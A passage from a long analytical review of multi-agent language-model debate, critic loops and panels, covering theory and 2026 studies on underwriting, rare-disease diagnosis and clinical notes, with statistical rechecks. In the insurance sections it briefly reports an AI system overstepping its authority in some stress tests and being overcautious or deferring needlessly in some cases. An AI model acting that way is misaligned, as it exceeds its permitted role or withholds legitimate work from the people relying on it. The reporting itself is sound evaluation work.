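The log of first answers is enough to measure this. Suppose two agents are each wrong on 20% of cases. With independent errors, both would be wrong on 4%. If both are actually wrong on 12%, the correlation is

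$$\frac{0.12 - 0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.5.$$

Debate can make agents' errors more correlated, because agents that read the same messages tend to make the same mistakes. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest in *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) that this is one reason debates often improve in early rounds and then decline. Each agent may still be getting slightly better while the vote loses the benefit of independent answers.

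### Why counting answers adds nothing on average

Choi and colleagues use a simple model to explain why debate gives weak results. In the model, agents learn from one another only by counting answers. An agent's belief is a set of counts, such as 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, which gives it a 60% chance of answering correctly. After each round, the agent adds one to the matching count for every answer it reads.

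Suppose five identical agents start with counts of 3 and 2, and each reads all five answers, including its own. On average, three of the five are right. The expected counts become 6 and 4, so the belief is still 60%.

This works for any starting point. Let $A$ be the total count and $p$ the share for the right answer, so that the right answer has a count of $pA$. If the agent reads $n$ answers that are each right with probability $p$, its expected belief afterwards is

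$$\frac{pA + np}{A + n} = p.$$

Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, because its expected next value equals its current value. An agent's belief can move a long way toward or away from the correct answer in a particular debate, but these gains and losses average out across debates. The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, and so does an agent that only rereads its own answers. If each agent reads only its neighbours, the condition can fail.

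Choi and colleagues conclude that voting "does essentially all the work", but the theorem concerns each agent's belief and doesn't determine the accuracy of the group's vote. The table continues the example for one round. All five agents read the same answers, so they end up with the same belief, and each then draws a new answer from it.

| Right answers among the five | Probability | New belief | Chance that the next vote is right |
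|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% | 94.2% |
| Average | | 60% | 66.7% |

The average belief stays at 60%, but the vote falls from 68.3% before the exchange to 66.7% after it. When agents start at 40%, the average also stays the same, but the vote rises from 31.7% to 33.3%.

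Outside this model, the accuracy of the majority vote can change much more, even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same. Suppose five agents decide three cases, and the numbers of right answers are 5, 2 and 2. Nine of the 15 answers are right, but the majority is right in only one case. If the exchange changes the numbers to 3, 3 and 3, nine answers are still right, but the majority is now right in all three cases. A constant individual belief therefore doesn't show whether debate helps the group, and the vote's accuracy has to be measured directly.

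### Whether agents really only count

Choi and colleagues' evidence for their model is mixed. On formal logic questions, they ran the next round of a debate five times from the same point and compared average accuracy before and after. The two averages were within 2.3 points of each other in all six comparisons. Over five rounds of debate, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy also stayed at about 80% on medical questions, but it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic.

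Those averages also seem to begin after the first exchange, when agents have the most to learn from one another. On arithmetic, Qwen's first average is 54.0%, about 27 points below the 81.4% that a single agent scored working alone, and a fall that large in one round is far from a martingale.

Hao and colleagues provide more direct evidence that agents do not only count how many peers support each answer. When right and wrong answers had the same number of supporters, GPT-4o abandoned the wrong ones more often. All three models also responded differently to an answer with a specific argument than to one with vague text. Counting still describes much of the behaviour, since the number of peers on each side was the best predictor of whether an agent would give up a right answer.

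Liu and colleagues add the missing element to the theory. In their version, an agent also adds counts from its own assessment of the arguments, which they call private critique. Suppose the agent in the example adds two such counts. If it divided them like its existing belief, 1.2 would go to the right answer and nothing would change. If it puts 1.6 on the right answer instead, its expected belief after the round is

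$$\frac{3 + 1.6 + 3}{5 + 2 + 5} = 0.633.$$

The gain is 3.3 points in this round. With the same advantage of 0.4, it would be only 2.1 points in the next, because the agent already has 12 counts and each new one changes its beliefs less. If the agent judges arguments badly and puts fewer than 1.2 counts on the right answer, debate makes its beliefs worse. In this model, debate between similar agents improves their beliefs only if they can tell good arguments from bad ones.

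### Mixing different models

Different models may make different mistakes, which would help a vote even without discussion. Choi and colleagues' theory gives less reason to expect the discussion itself to help. Suppose one agent has counts of 9 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, a 90% belief in the right answer, and another has counts of 3 and 7, a 30% belief. On average, 1.2 of their two answers are right. After each agent reads both answers, the weaker agent's expected belief rises to 35% and the stronger one's falls to 85%, so the average stays at 60%. To do better, the group has to give more weight to the more accurate agent.

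The mixed teams that Ferreira and colleagues and Bertalanič and Fortuna tested fit this fairly well, since debate gave them no consistent advantage.

Giving copies of one model different roles takes fewer resources but is less likely to make their errors differ. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B roles such as doctor, psychologist and programmer. On 272 medical questions, debates in which agents read one another directly got three to five more questions right than a vote. On school mathematics, with a different set of roles, every debate scored 5 to 35 points lower than the vote.

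### Choosing which messages agents read

When four of five agents give the same answer for the same reason, reading all four adds little. In *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Nguyen, Gupta and Le), a separate model call selects the responses that disagree most with one another and with the current majority. Agents then read those responses unedited, along with the majority answer and a score for how uncertain each response was. In the paper's example, two agents calculate 117 and one correctly calculates 124. The selection step keeps the lone answer, and the group's final answer is 124.

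The table gives average accuracy over six tasks for four agents.

| Model | Majority vote | Ordinary debate | Debate with selected messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

Selection beat ordinary debate by 2 to 10 points and the vote by 1 to 6, but the comparison with the vote favors selection. The vote used four calls, while two rounds of debate used 12 calls plus those for the filter, and the researchers reported whichever round scored better. With Falcon, selection's lead over the vote comes entirely from formal logic, and the vote is ahead on average across the other five tasks. On professional medicine, selection led the vote by between 0.1 and 1.5 points.

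It is also unclear how much disagreement itself contributed. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the filter kept an average of 3.7 of the four messages on arithmetic, so it removed very little. With Qwen2.5-3B, selecting similar answers instead of disagreeing ones scored 73.0% on arithmetic, compared with 79.7% for the full method and 46.3% for ordinary debate. On formal logic, the two kinds of selection scored about one point apart. Such a filter also favors a lone answer whether it is right or wrong, so in the restaurant debate it would probably pass on Agent 5's misreading of the guidelines along with Agent 4's discovery of the bar.

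### Giving more weight to what agents can check

Choi and colleagues tested how much a debate could gain if agents never gave up a right answer. They used the answer key to lock each agent's answer as soon as it was right. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over seven tasks rose to about 83%, compared with 77% for a vote. Accuracy on professional medicine reached 89% to 90%, compared with 79%. Many of these debates therefore contained a right answer that the group failed to keep.

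Without the answer key, the researchers tried using the majority answer as a guide. In one version, agents that agreed with the majority kept their answers. In another, each agent adopted the majority answer with 30% probability. Both versions raised the average accuracy for two rounds of debate from 73% to 76%, which was only close to the accuracy of majority voting.

A better guide would be evidence that doesn't depend on how many agents agree, such as a calculation a program can rerun or a verified quotation like those in Khan and colleagues' judged debates. In the restaurant debate, Agent 4 could show the others the cocktail list. None of these studies measured how much of the gain from the answer key a peer debate could recover with such checks.

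### Training models to debate

Most models learn to solve problems alone and have no specific practice at assessing other agents' solutions. Liu and colleagues add that practice to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes solutions and a program rewards the right ones. For each mathematics problem:

1. The model writes eight solutions.
2. The program picks two of them, in the best version one with the most common answer and one with the second most common.
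3. The model reads both, in random order, and writes new solutions.
4. Training rewards right answers from both rounds.

They compared this with the same kind of training without steps 2 and 3. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition-style mathematics problems. The debate had five agents and one exchange, which took ten calls. The larger vote had 4 answers on MATH500 and 32 on the other three sets.

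| Model | Training | Vote among five | Debate among five | Larger vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Standard | 32.8% | 33.6% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | With debate | 34.1% | 35.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Standard | 52.8% | 52.9% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | With debate | 54.2% | 57.7% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard | 54.2% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | With debate | 56.7% | 61.6% | 65.0% |

For the largest model, debate lowered accuracy by 0.6 points after standard training and raised it by 4.9 points after debate training. The theory predicts this difference if practice makes agents better at assessing arguments. The debate-trained models also gave better first answers, but they had up to twice as many solutions per problem to learn from, which could explain some of that improvement.

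The results don't show that a trained model should debate instead of voting. The larger vote had the highest average in every row, but on three of the sets it used about three times as many calls as the ten-call debate. The vote among five used half as many calls as the debate, and a vote among ten would use the same number. On MATH500, where the larger vote used only four answers, it scored 88.4% with the trained 8B model, and the debate scored 88.2%.

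The training also depends on problems whose answers a program can check. An insurer could instead use past applications labeled by experts, but the model would learn to prefer whichever arguments led to the recorded decision, even when that decision was wrong.

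## Results on expert-labelled decisions

Most of the experiments so far used exam questions or puzzles. Seven studies from 2026 tried critics, panels and debates on tasks closer to professional work, such as underwriting, diagnosis and reviewing research papers. The two that tested a critic most directly got opposite results. An insurance system became four points more accurate with a critic, while a diagnostic system that used one scored 21 points lower than a single agent.

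### An insurance critic that could approve the draft

Roy and Singh took their 500 cases from a collection of about 1,000 underwriting conversations supplied by Snorkel AI, a data company. Experienced underwriters decided the right answer for each case by consensus, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The Proposer and the Critic, both Claude Sonnet 4.5, received relevant extracts from the insurer's guidelines.

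The Critic's instructions told it to:

- check every stated fact against the submission
- look for unsupported assumptions, breaches of the guidelines and faulty logic
- invent at least one hypothetical scenario to test the decision
- approve the draft only if it could verify every material claim
- list the problems by severity, or explain why there were none

The Proposer then revised its recommendation once. In one case, an apartment building from 1970 had a good claims record, and the Proposer recommended binding the policy at a reduced premium. The inspection report showed the building still had its original wiring. The Critic cited the guideline on electrical systems in pre-1980 buildings, and the Proposer added a condition that the owner update the wiring within a year. The human underwriter had independently reached the same decision.

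| | Proposer alone | With Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 500 cases | 92% | 96% |
| Accuracy, 100 simple cases | 98% | 99% |
| Accuracy, 250 medium cases | 93% | 97% |
| Accuracy, 150 complex cases | 85% | 93% |
| Cases with unsupported claims | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Key risk factors identified | 88% | 95% |

The gain was larger on harder cases, where the Proposer had made more mistakes. There was about one more correct decision among the simple cases, ten more among the medium ones and twelve more among the complex ones. An example of an unsupported claim would be that a property has a monitored alarm when the submission never mentions one.

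The Critic caught 87% of the problems in the drafts, and 12% of its flags were mistaken. The revisions fixed 91% of the problems it flagged. These rates cover problems of every kind, such as a missing condition or an invented alarm, so the 87% isn't the share of wrong decisions that the Critic caught. It flagged 45% of the cases, or about 225, but only about 40 drafts had the wrong decision. At least 185 of the flagged drafts therefore had the right decision, and revising them risked making it wrong. Roy and Singh don't report how many decisions the loop corrected or how many it made wrong.

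Smaller stress tests also compared the Proposer alone with the full system. In 30 cases with deliberate contradictions, the Proposer alone detected 13 and the full system detected 27. In 20 cases from unfamiliar lines of business, the Proposer alone deferred to a human in 4, and the full system deferred in all 20. A system that deferred on everything would also score 20 out of 20, so this second result shows little without a count of needless referrals on similar cases. In the main test, the full system was overcautious in about 3% of cases.

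The Proposer and the Critic used the same model, which may have left them with some of the same blind spots. One property had a daycare centre on the premises, which triggered a special underwriting rule, and neither agent fully recognised this.

The study lacks a no-peer control and a matched vote. Experts reviewed the outputs and classified the errors, but the paper doesn't say whether they knew which system had produced each output. It is also unclear how well people do on these cases. The manual process scores 100% by definition, because underwriters' decisions are the labels, yet Roy and Singh also give a human benchmark of 98% on complex cases.

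### A diagnostic critic that had to object

Almasoud (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, tested GPT-5.1 on 302 cases from 33 categories of rare disease. Each case gave the patient's history, examination and first test results. The label was the confirmed diagnosis in the original case report. GPT-5.1 played every role in four arrangements:

- A single agent names the most likely diagnosis without any intermediate steps.
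- In a three-stage review, a resident lists three diagnoses, a senior resident cuts the list to two, and an attending physician picks one.
- In a specialist panel, a pathologist, an internist and a radiologist each give an independent opinion, and a chairman decides.
- In a judged debate, a Proposer names a diagnosis, a Critic looks for evidence against it, the Proposer defends it, and a Judge decides.

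The Critic had to find contradictory evidence however strong the diagnosis was.

GPT-5.1 also marked the answers. An exact match or synonym earned 10 points, and a closely related diagnosis, such as "muscular dystrophy" for a patient with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, earned 5. Almasoud calls the average mark "accuracy", but it includes the half marks, so it isn't the share of diagnoses that were exactly right. A keyword search checked whether the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in each discussion.

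| Arrangement | Calls | Average mark | Right diagnosis named in the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 48.5% | – |
| Three-stage review | 3 | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Specialist panel | 4 | 49.8% | 51.3% |
| Critic and Judge | 4 | 27.3% | 44.0% |

The review and the panel beat the single agent by the equivalent of about four exact diagnoses, using three or four times as many calls. The debate did far worse than any other arrangement, even though the right diagnosis often came up.

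In the table, the right diagnosis appeared in 44.0% of the debate discussions, or 133 cases, but an average mark of 27.3% allows at most 82 exact matches. So in at least 51 cases the right diagnosis came up and the Judge chose something else, although some of those choices may have earned half marks. The same calculation gives at least 12 such cases for the three-stage review and at least five for the panel. The keyword search is crude because it misses synonyms and counts a disease that an agent mentioned only to rule it out.

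Almasoud read the transcripts and found that this happened in two ways. Sometimes the Proposer named the right disease, but the Judge rejected it because of the Critic's plausible but irrelevant objections. At other times the Critic named the right disease, but the Proposer defended its own wrong answer well enough for the Judge to keep it. Since both sides persuaded the Judge too easily, telling it to trust the Proposer more would fix the first problem but worsen the second. Almasoud doesn't report how often each happened.

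The debate scored furthest below the single agent in disease groups where the single agent had a perfect average, which left no room for improvement. On allergic diseases, the single agent averaged 10 out of 10 and the debate averaged 4. On childhood rheumatic diseases, the single agent averaged 10 and the debate averaged 5.

These categories are very small, though. The marks for allergic diseases are consistent with a group of five cases. Almasoud recommends choosing the arrangement to suit the case, partly because the panel averaged 5.0 on respiratory diseases and the single agent averaged 1.4. Those averages are consistent with a group of seven cases, in which the whole difference would come from the panel getting two more exact diagnoses and one more closely related diagnosis than the single agent.

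Almasoud didn't mark the Proposer's first diagnosis. If it was about as good as the single agent's, the debate that followed lowered the score by about 21 points. But the Proposer had a different prompt, which could have made its first answers worse. The paper reports no human check of GPT-5.1's marks. The published protocol lists the debate, but not the patient's file, as the Judge's input. If the Judge didn't have the file, it could not have checked the Critic's evidence. The protocol may just be abbreviated, though, because it also omits the file for the panel's chairman, who did have it.

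### What could explain the opposite results

It is tempting to blame the forced objections, but the two tests differed in many other ways.

| | Insurance | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's task | Find problems or explain why there are none | Find evidence against the diagnosis |
| Who decides after the criticism | The Proposer | A separate Judge |
| Possible answers | Bind, decline or refer | Any disease |
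| Score without a critic | 92% | 48.5% |
| Scoring | Match with the underwriters' decision | GPT-5.1's marks, with half marks for close answers |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |

Several of these could have contributed. The insurance Proposer could ignore a bad objection, while the diagnostic Proposer had to persuade the Judge to reject it. The tasks also differ in what a critic can find. Underwriting mistakes often come from overlooking a fact in the file, such as the old wiring. In a first consultation for a rare disease, even the right diagnosis may leave a symptom unexplained, so a Critic searching for contradictions can probably find one.

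The starting scores don't explain the loss by themselves. With more wrong answers to repair, the diagnostic Critic had more room to help.

Rerunning the rare-disease cases with one change at a time would show which differences matter. One version would let the Critic report no fault, and another would let the Proposer make the final decision. Scoring the first diagnosis as well as the final one would show how many answers each version corrected and how many it changed from right to wrong.

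### One critic method, three models

The choice of model alone may turn a gain into a loss. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) compared eight methods on 2,000 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital. Each model read a patient's notes with the discharge diagnoses removed, then had to pick those diagnoses from a list that also contained wrong ones. The labels were individual diagnoses that a language model had extracted from the hospital's discharge summaries.

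One method added a critic called the devil's advocate. The last column of the table shows Lu, Lin and Zhang's own system. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which the method picked exactly the right set of diagnoses.

| Model | Single call | Majority vote | Devil's advocate | Adaptive panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.25 | 66.55 | 57.20 | 67.10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.60 | 58.05 | 65.50 | 64.20 |
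| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.45 | 58.60 | 47.47 | 63.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.65 | – | – | 75.65 |

Compared with a single call, the devil's advocate gained 13 points with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but lost 13 with GPT-OSS. It was the best method with Gemma.

The loss with GPT-OSS is less certain than it looks. A score over all 2,000 cases would be a multiple of 0.05 points, so 47.47% can't be a share of all of them. Some answers were presumably missing, but Lu and colleagues don't explain this. On their other measure, an F1 score that gives credit for partly correct sets, the devil's advocate and the single call scored almost the same with GPT-OSS (75.6 and 75.8).

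The adaptive panel starts with an attending physician, which judges every diagnosis on the list and then chooses three specialists to suit the patient. Each specialist votes to keep or refuse each diagnosis, or stays neutral, and quotes evidence from the notes. What happens next depends on the votes:

1. If every specialist with an opinion agrees, and they outnumber the neutral ones, their verdict stands.
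2. If they agree but don't outnumber the neutral ones, or if all are neutral, the attending physician's first judgement stands.
3. If some vote to keep the diagnosis and others to refuse it, the attending physician reads their arguments and decides.

In one case, two specialists rejected a diagnosis of mastitis (inflammation of the breast) because the patient had no fever and scans showed no abscess. The third voted to keep it because the breast was red and swollen. The attending physician agreed with the third, reasoning that redness and swelling were direct evidence, while fever and an abscess might appear only later. The hospital had recorded mastitis, so the panel kept a correct diagnosis that a majority vote would have removed. But Lu and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and they don't report how often the attending physician overruled a majority that was right.

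The panel had the highest score with Llama and GPT-OSS, but its lead over majority voting with Llama was only 0.55 points, or 11 cases out of 2,000. The panel used about 15,500 tokens per case, and majority voting used 6,300. With GPT-5.4, the strongest model, the panel scored one point higher than a single call. Lu and colleagues didn't test majority voting with that model because of the cost.

The voting results are puzzling. Every call ran at temperature zero, so a vote among identical prompts should add little. One method took ten answers from Llama and scored 45.05%, barely above the single call. But the majority vote, which also used identical prompts for all its agents, scored 66.55%. Voting alone can't easily explain the 22-point gain over the single call. The voting agents may have had a better prompt than the single call. If so, some of the gains by the panel and the devil's advocate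 may also come from their prompts.

### Debate inside a larger system

Some systems combine debate with other improvements, which makes it hard to tell how much the debate contributes. *BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system, which looks for errors in clinical notes. Medical experts had planted an error, such as a wrong diagnosis or treatment, in 311 of the 597 notes. The labels on those notes are very reliable because the errors were planted, but planted errors may differ from the ones doctors make. The other 286 notes could also contain unnoticed errors.

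Two agents examine each note, presuming it is correct. One looks up evidence in pages from the Mayo Clinic, a US medical centre, and the other in pages from WebMD, a health website. If they disagree about whether there is an error, which term is wrong, or what should replace it, each writes a counterargument. A judge then reads their arguments and evidence from both websites, but not the note. Finally, fixed rules can overturn a finding of error, for instance if neither agent has named both a wrong term and its correction.

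The table shows the results with GPT-4o when the prompts included a few labelled examples. The last column can be calculated from the accuracy and the share of errors caught.

| System | Accuracy | Errors caught | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with Mayo Clinic pages | 57.3% | 28.0% | about 11% |
| One agent with WebMD pages | 59.0% | 29.9% | about 9% |
| Debate without either website | 55.9% | 80.2% | about 70% |
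| Full system | 69.1% | 63.9% | about 25% |

Flagging every note, which takes no judgement, would score 52.1%, and debate without the websites scored only slightly higher. The full system caught fewer errors than debate without the websites but raised far fewer false alarms.

You et al. conclude that looking up evidence and debating complement each other. They may be right, but the fixed rules could also explain much of the improvement, because they mostly turn findings of error into findings of no error. The researchers didn't test the system without these rules, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the debate without the websites used them.

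The comparison with the single agents also lacks two baselines. The full system makes four to six calls and uses both websites, while each single agent uses only one. A single agent with access to both would show how much the second website adds, and a vote among several such agents would show whether the debate adds anything further.

Changing the model or the prompt affected the score about as much as changing the system. When the prompt included labelled examples, the full system scored 61.5% with the newer GPT-5.2, nearly eight points lower than with GPT-4o. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, adding the examples lowered the score from 69.2% to 53.9% because they led the system to flag most notes.

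Lv, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Like a Clinician*, tested the parts of their system by adding them one at a time. They ran it with GPT-4.1 Mini on data from 1,000 heart patients in the same hospital database that Lu, Lin and Zhang used. The system first writes a profile of the patient that separates new symptoms from long-standing conditions. It then plans which evidence to look at, predicts what that evidence will show, and revises its plan if the prediction is wrong.

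In the last stage, a judge sorts the proposed diagnoses into confident, ambiguous and incorrect. An "angel" agent argues for each ambiguous diagnosis and a "devil" agent argues against it, then the judge keeps, changes or drops it. Confident diagnoses skip this step, whereas the rare-disease debate challenged even diagnoses that nobody doubted.

| Parts in use | Main diagnosis right | F1 over all diagnoses |
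|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 74.1% | 32.0 |
| With patient profile | 75.4% | 39.0 |
| With profile and planning | 86.7% | 44.5 |
| With profile, planning, judge and debate | 86.3% | 47.5 |

The system's whole gain in finding the main diagnosis came before the judge and debate were added. Adding them led to four fewer right answers out of 1,000, a difference that could easily be chance because each version ran only once. A reader who compared only the first and last rows might credit the debate with part of the 12-point gain.

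The last stage did improve the full list of diagnoses, which averages about 14 per patient across the full dataset. Part of that improvement may not come from debate, because the same stage also removes diagnoses that the judge considers incorrect and rewrites the rest in standard medical terms. A program counted a diagnosis as right if its wording was similar enough in meaning to the recorded one, so using standard terms could have raised the score. The planning stage also combines several things, including searches of outside sources, so its 11-point gain can't be credited to planning alone.

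### Feedback on written work

A critic can also check a document that a model has written. In LiveClin, adding a critic raised the share of exam questions that physicians approved from 84.5% to 93.0%. Wang and colleagues had one copy of OpenAI's o3 write a set of questions about each case report and another criticise their medical accuracy and difficulty. The first copy then revised them, up to ten times. If the set still failed the critic's check, the system discarded it.

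In that test on 200 case reports, the critic also made the questions harder. The share of questions that three weaker models all answered correctly fell from 16.5% to 5.5%.

Discarding the worst sets can explain only some of the rise in the pass rate. When Wang and colleagues built the full exam, they discarded 58 of 2,150 sets, or 2.7%. If they discarded a similar share in the test on 200 reports, and all of those sets would have failed, this would have raised the pass rate by a little over two points. The remaining six points or so could come from the criticism or from repeated attempts, since the study did not have o3 revise its questions without a critic.

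The pass rate was lower, at 89.5%, in another version where a third copy of o3 reviewed the finished questions and gave the physicians notes on possible flaws, with evidence from the case report. Wang and colleagues say the notes helped the physicians find subtle flaws they would otherwise have missed. If so, the 93.0% pass rate was somewhat too high. Similar notes might also have led the physicians to fail more of the questions written without a critic, so the size of the critic's benefit is uncertain.

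Debate did worse than a single call at giving advice on research papers, a task that, unlike exam questions, has no source text to check answers against. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) compared three AI-written reports on each of 44 meta-analyses in economics (papers that combine the results of earlier studies). One report came from a single pass by a frontier model. The other two came from mad-research and paper-workshop, debate tools that Havranek and Irsova had built themselves.

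The papers' authors ranked the reports by how useful they would be for improving the paper, without knowing which system wrote each one. All the reports followed the same template and were about the same length, so none could win on length alone. Havranek and Irsova also registered their plan beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results.

The authors preferred the single pass, although the researchers had expected their debate tools to win. On average, the single pass ranked 0.66 places above mad-research (95% interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). If every author ranked all three reports, the average ranks were about 1.6 for the single pass, 2.2 for paper-workshop and 2.3 for mad-research. Paper-workshop used roughly 30 times as many tokens as the single pass.

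These rankings measure how useful the authors found the reports, not how accurate the reports were. An author might dislike a report because it raises a serious problem that would take months to fix. The papers were also finished, so the result may not apply to early drafts, where there is more to change.

The study also shows that rankings can depend heavily on who does the ranking. Havranek and Irsova also asked three AI judges to rank the reports. One of them, Gemini, whose model family had written none of the reports, would have put paper-workshop first. The AI judges almost always put the journal's real referee report last, while authors who remembered their real report usually put it first. Lu and colleagues used only an AI judge to rank the hospital summaries that their panel wrote. The panel came first on most measures, but doctors might have ranked the summaries differently.

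## Checking published small gains

Roy and Singh's insurance critic raised accuracy by four points, and Almasoud's three-stage review of rare diseases raised the average mark by 1.5 points. Neither study reports how many cases got better and how many got worse, but the published figures narrow the possibilities enough to show that chance is a poor explanation for the insurance gain and could easily explain the diagnostic gain.

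### Reconstructing the insurance counts

Roy and Singh report a McNemar p-value of 0.003 for the rise from 460 to 480 correct decisions out of 500. The repairs must exceed the breaks by 20, so we can try pairs of counts with that difference and see which one gives the reported p-value. We reconstructed the counts in this table, and they don't come from the paper.

| Repaired | Broken | Exact p | 95% interval for the gain |
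|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.000002 | 2.3 to 5.7 points |
| 31 | 11 | 0.003 | 1.5 to 6.5 points |
| 40 | 20 | 0.013 | 1.0 to 7.0 points |
| 60 | 40 | 0.057 | 0.1 to 7.9 points |

The only pair of counts with an exact p-value that rounds to 0.003 is 31 repairs and 11 breaks. Under common approximations to the test, nearby pairs from 30 and 10 to 33 and 13 would also fit, but they move the ends of the interval by only about 0.1 points.

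In the last row, the same gain is no longer significant. (The interval just excludes zero because its formula is approximate.) That row could describe a rise from 80% to 84%, but not this study, because it includes 60 repairs and this Proposer made only 40 wrong decisions. At 92%, the least favourable possibility is that the loop repaired all 40 errors and broke 20 right decisions, which still gives a p-value of 0.013. If the two accuracy figures are right, they are good evidence against chance even if the reported p-value is wrong.

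The same results table reports two equal gains with different p-values. "Evidence completeness" also rose four points, from 87% to 91%, but with a p-value of 0.042. If that measure counts cases, the exact test implies about 54 cases that improved and 34 that got worse.

Two rough checks suggest that 31 and 11 are plausible counts for the decisions. First, repairing 31 of 40 errors is a repair rate of 78%, close to the 79% obtained by multiplying the reported catch and fix rates (87% and 91%), although those rates cover problems of every kind. Second, Wang found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores on a question is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy of one of them. With $p = 0.92$ and a four-point gain, this rule of thumb predicts about 38 discordant cases, compared with 42 in the reconstruction.

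On these counts, the gain is 3.1 standard errors from zero, above the 2.8 implied by Kotawala's standard for a test with enough cases. If the true gain is four points, a repeat on 500 similar cases would have about an 88% chance of reaching significance. The main results table gives p-values for six measures, including accuracy. A Bonferroni correction for all six would raise the p-value for accuracy from 0.003 to 0.018.

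### Which inconsistencies matter

Several other figures in the insurance paper don't add up, but most have little bearing on the rise from 92% to 96%.

| Reported figure | Recalculation | Effect on the accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Wilson" intervals of 89.4–94.6% and 94.2–97.8% | Wilson intervals aren't symmetric at these accuracies. They would be 89.3–94.1% and 93.9–97.4%. | None, since neither is an interval for the gain |
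| Overstepping authority in 7 of 25 tests without the Critic and 0 of 25 with it, Fisher's test p = 0.006 | Fisher's test gives 0.0096. If both systems took the same 25 tests, McNemar's test is the right one and gives 0.016. | None, since this was a separate test |
| Human accuracy of 100% overall and 98% on complex cases | Underwriters can't score 98% if their own decisions are the labels. | None, but the comparison with people has no clear basis |
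| Accuracy on simple, medium and complex cases | The three levels add up to 458 or 459 right decisions for the Proposer and 480 to 482 with the Critic. | The gain may be 21 to 24 decisions instead of 20 |
| Unsupported claims in 11.3% of cases, and guideline compliance of 98.5% | These would be 56.5 and 492.5 cases out of 500. | None directly, but neither can be a simple count over 500 cases |

Both impossible counts end in exactly half a case, which could come from averaging the counts of two reviewers or two runs. Roy and Singh don't mention averaging.

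The figures for the Critic's false alarms may mix two definitions. Roy and Singh say that 12% of its flags were mistaken, and also that false alarms occurred in about 5% of cases. The Critic flagged about 225 cases with an average of 2.3 flags each, so 12% of its flags would be about 62. If those were all in 5% of cases, or about 25, each of these cases would have about 2.5 false flags on average, which is more than the 2.3 flags of any kind in the average flagged case. The two figures agree if the 12% is a share of flagged cases, because 12% of 225 is 27 cases, or 5.4% of the total.

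### What the labels were

The labels raise a more serious doubt. The Snorkel AI dataset that Roy and Singh used appears to be the one behind the company's *SnorkelUnderwrite* benchmark, which has the same subject and 10 to 20 turns per conversation. Snorkel also published that benchmark on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. But its tasks don't include deciding whether to bind, decline or refer an application, which is the decision the study scored.

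Its developers, Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, list six tasks:

- deciding whether the insurer accepts this kind of business at all (its "appetite")
- suggesting other types of insurance to offer
- deciding whether the applicant counts as a small business
- finding the applicant's industry code
- setting policy limits
- setting deductibles

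The appetite check comes closest to a decision to bind, since being outside the insurer's appetite is a reason to decline. But a business of an acceptable kind can still be a bad risk, so passing the check isn't enough reason to bind.

Snorkel AI used GPT-4.1 to compare each model's answer with a "programmatically generated reference", whereas Roy and Singh say their right answers came from a consensus of underwriters. According to Snorkel AI's *Building the benchmark* (2025), the experts helped develop the business rules, realistic company profiles and appropriate responses. Dsouza and colleagues report that the experts accepted 55% of the first tasks as realistic, and 88% after revisions. This review is useful quality control, but it differs from having several underwriters independently decide what to do with an application.

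The benchmark's case files also differ from those in the insurance paper. GPT-4.1 generated the fictional applicants, and each profile gives the company's name, operations, location, staff, revenue and payroll, with vehicles and basic property details where relevant. The profiles don't include menus, inspection reports or claims histories, which the insurance paper's two example cases depend on. The benchmark's fictional insurer sells six kinds of insurance, but not the liquor liability insurance that the critic system suggested for the restaurant.

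Roy and Singh may have written new case files based on the dataset and had underwriters label them, but they don't describe doing so. They may instead have converted the rule-based answers into decisions. The labels would then come from written guidelines much like those the Critic was checking, so the gain would show better rule-following but would be weak evidence of better judgement. Without the 500 cases and their labels, nobody outside the study can tell which decisions became more accurate.

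### What else could have caused the gain

Comparing the Proposer alone with the full system can't isolate the effect of self-critique without a no-peer control and a vote, although Roy and Singh say it does.

There is some reason to think that a vote could have helped. Dsouza and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to four times on their underwriting tasks, using a measure that counts a task as solved only if every run is right. Correctness fell by roughly 20% over four runs. For a model that starts at 90%, this is a fall to about 72%. (Their table gives Claude 90.3% and their text 88.3%, a discrepancy half the size of the insurance gain.)

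That fall sets a minimum on how often two runs differ. If a model has probability $p$ of being right on a task, it is right four times in a row with probability $p^4$, and

$$p - p^4 = p(1-p)(1+p+p^2) \le 3p(1-p).$$

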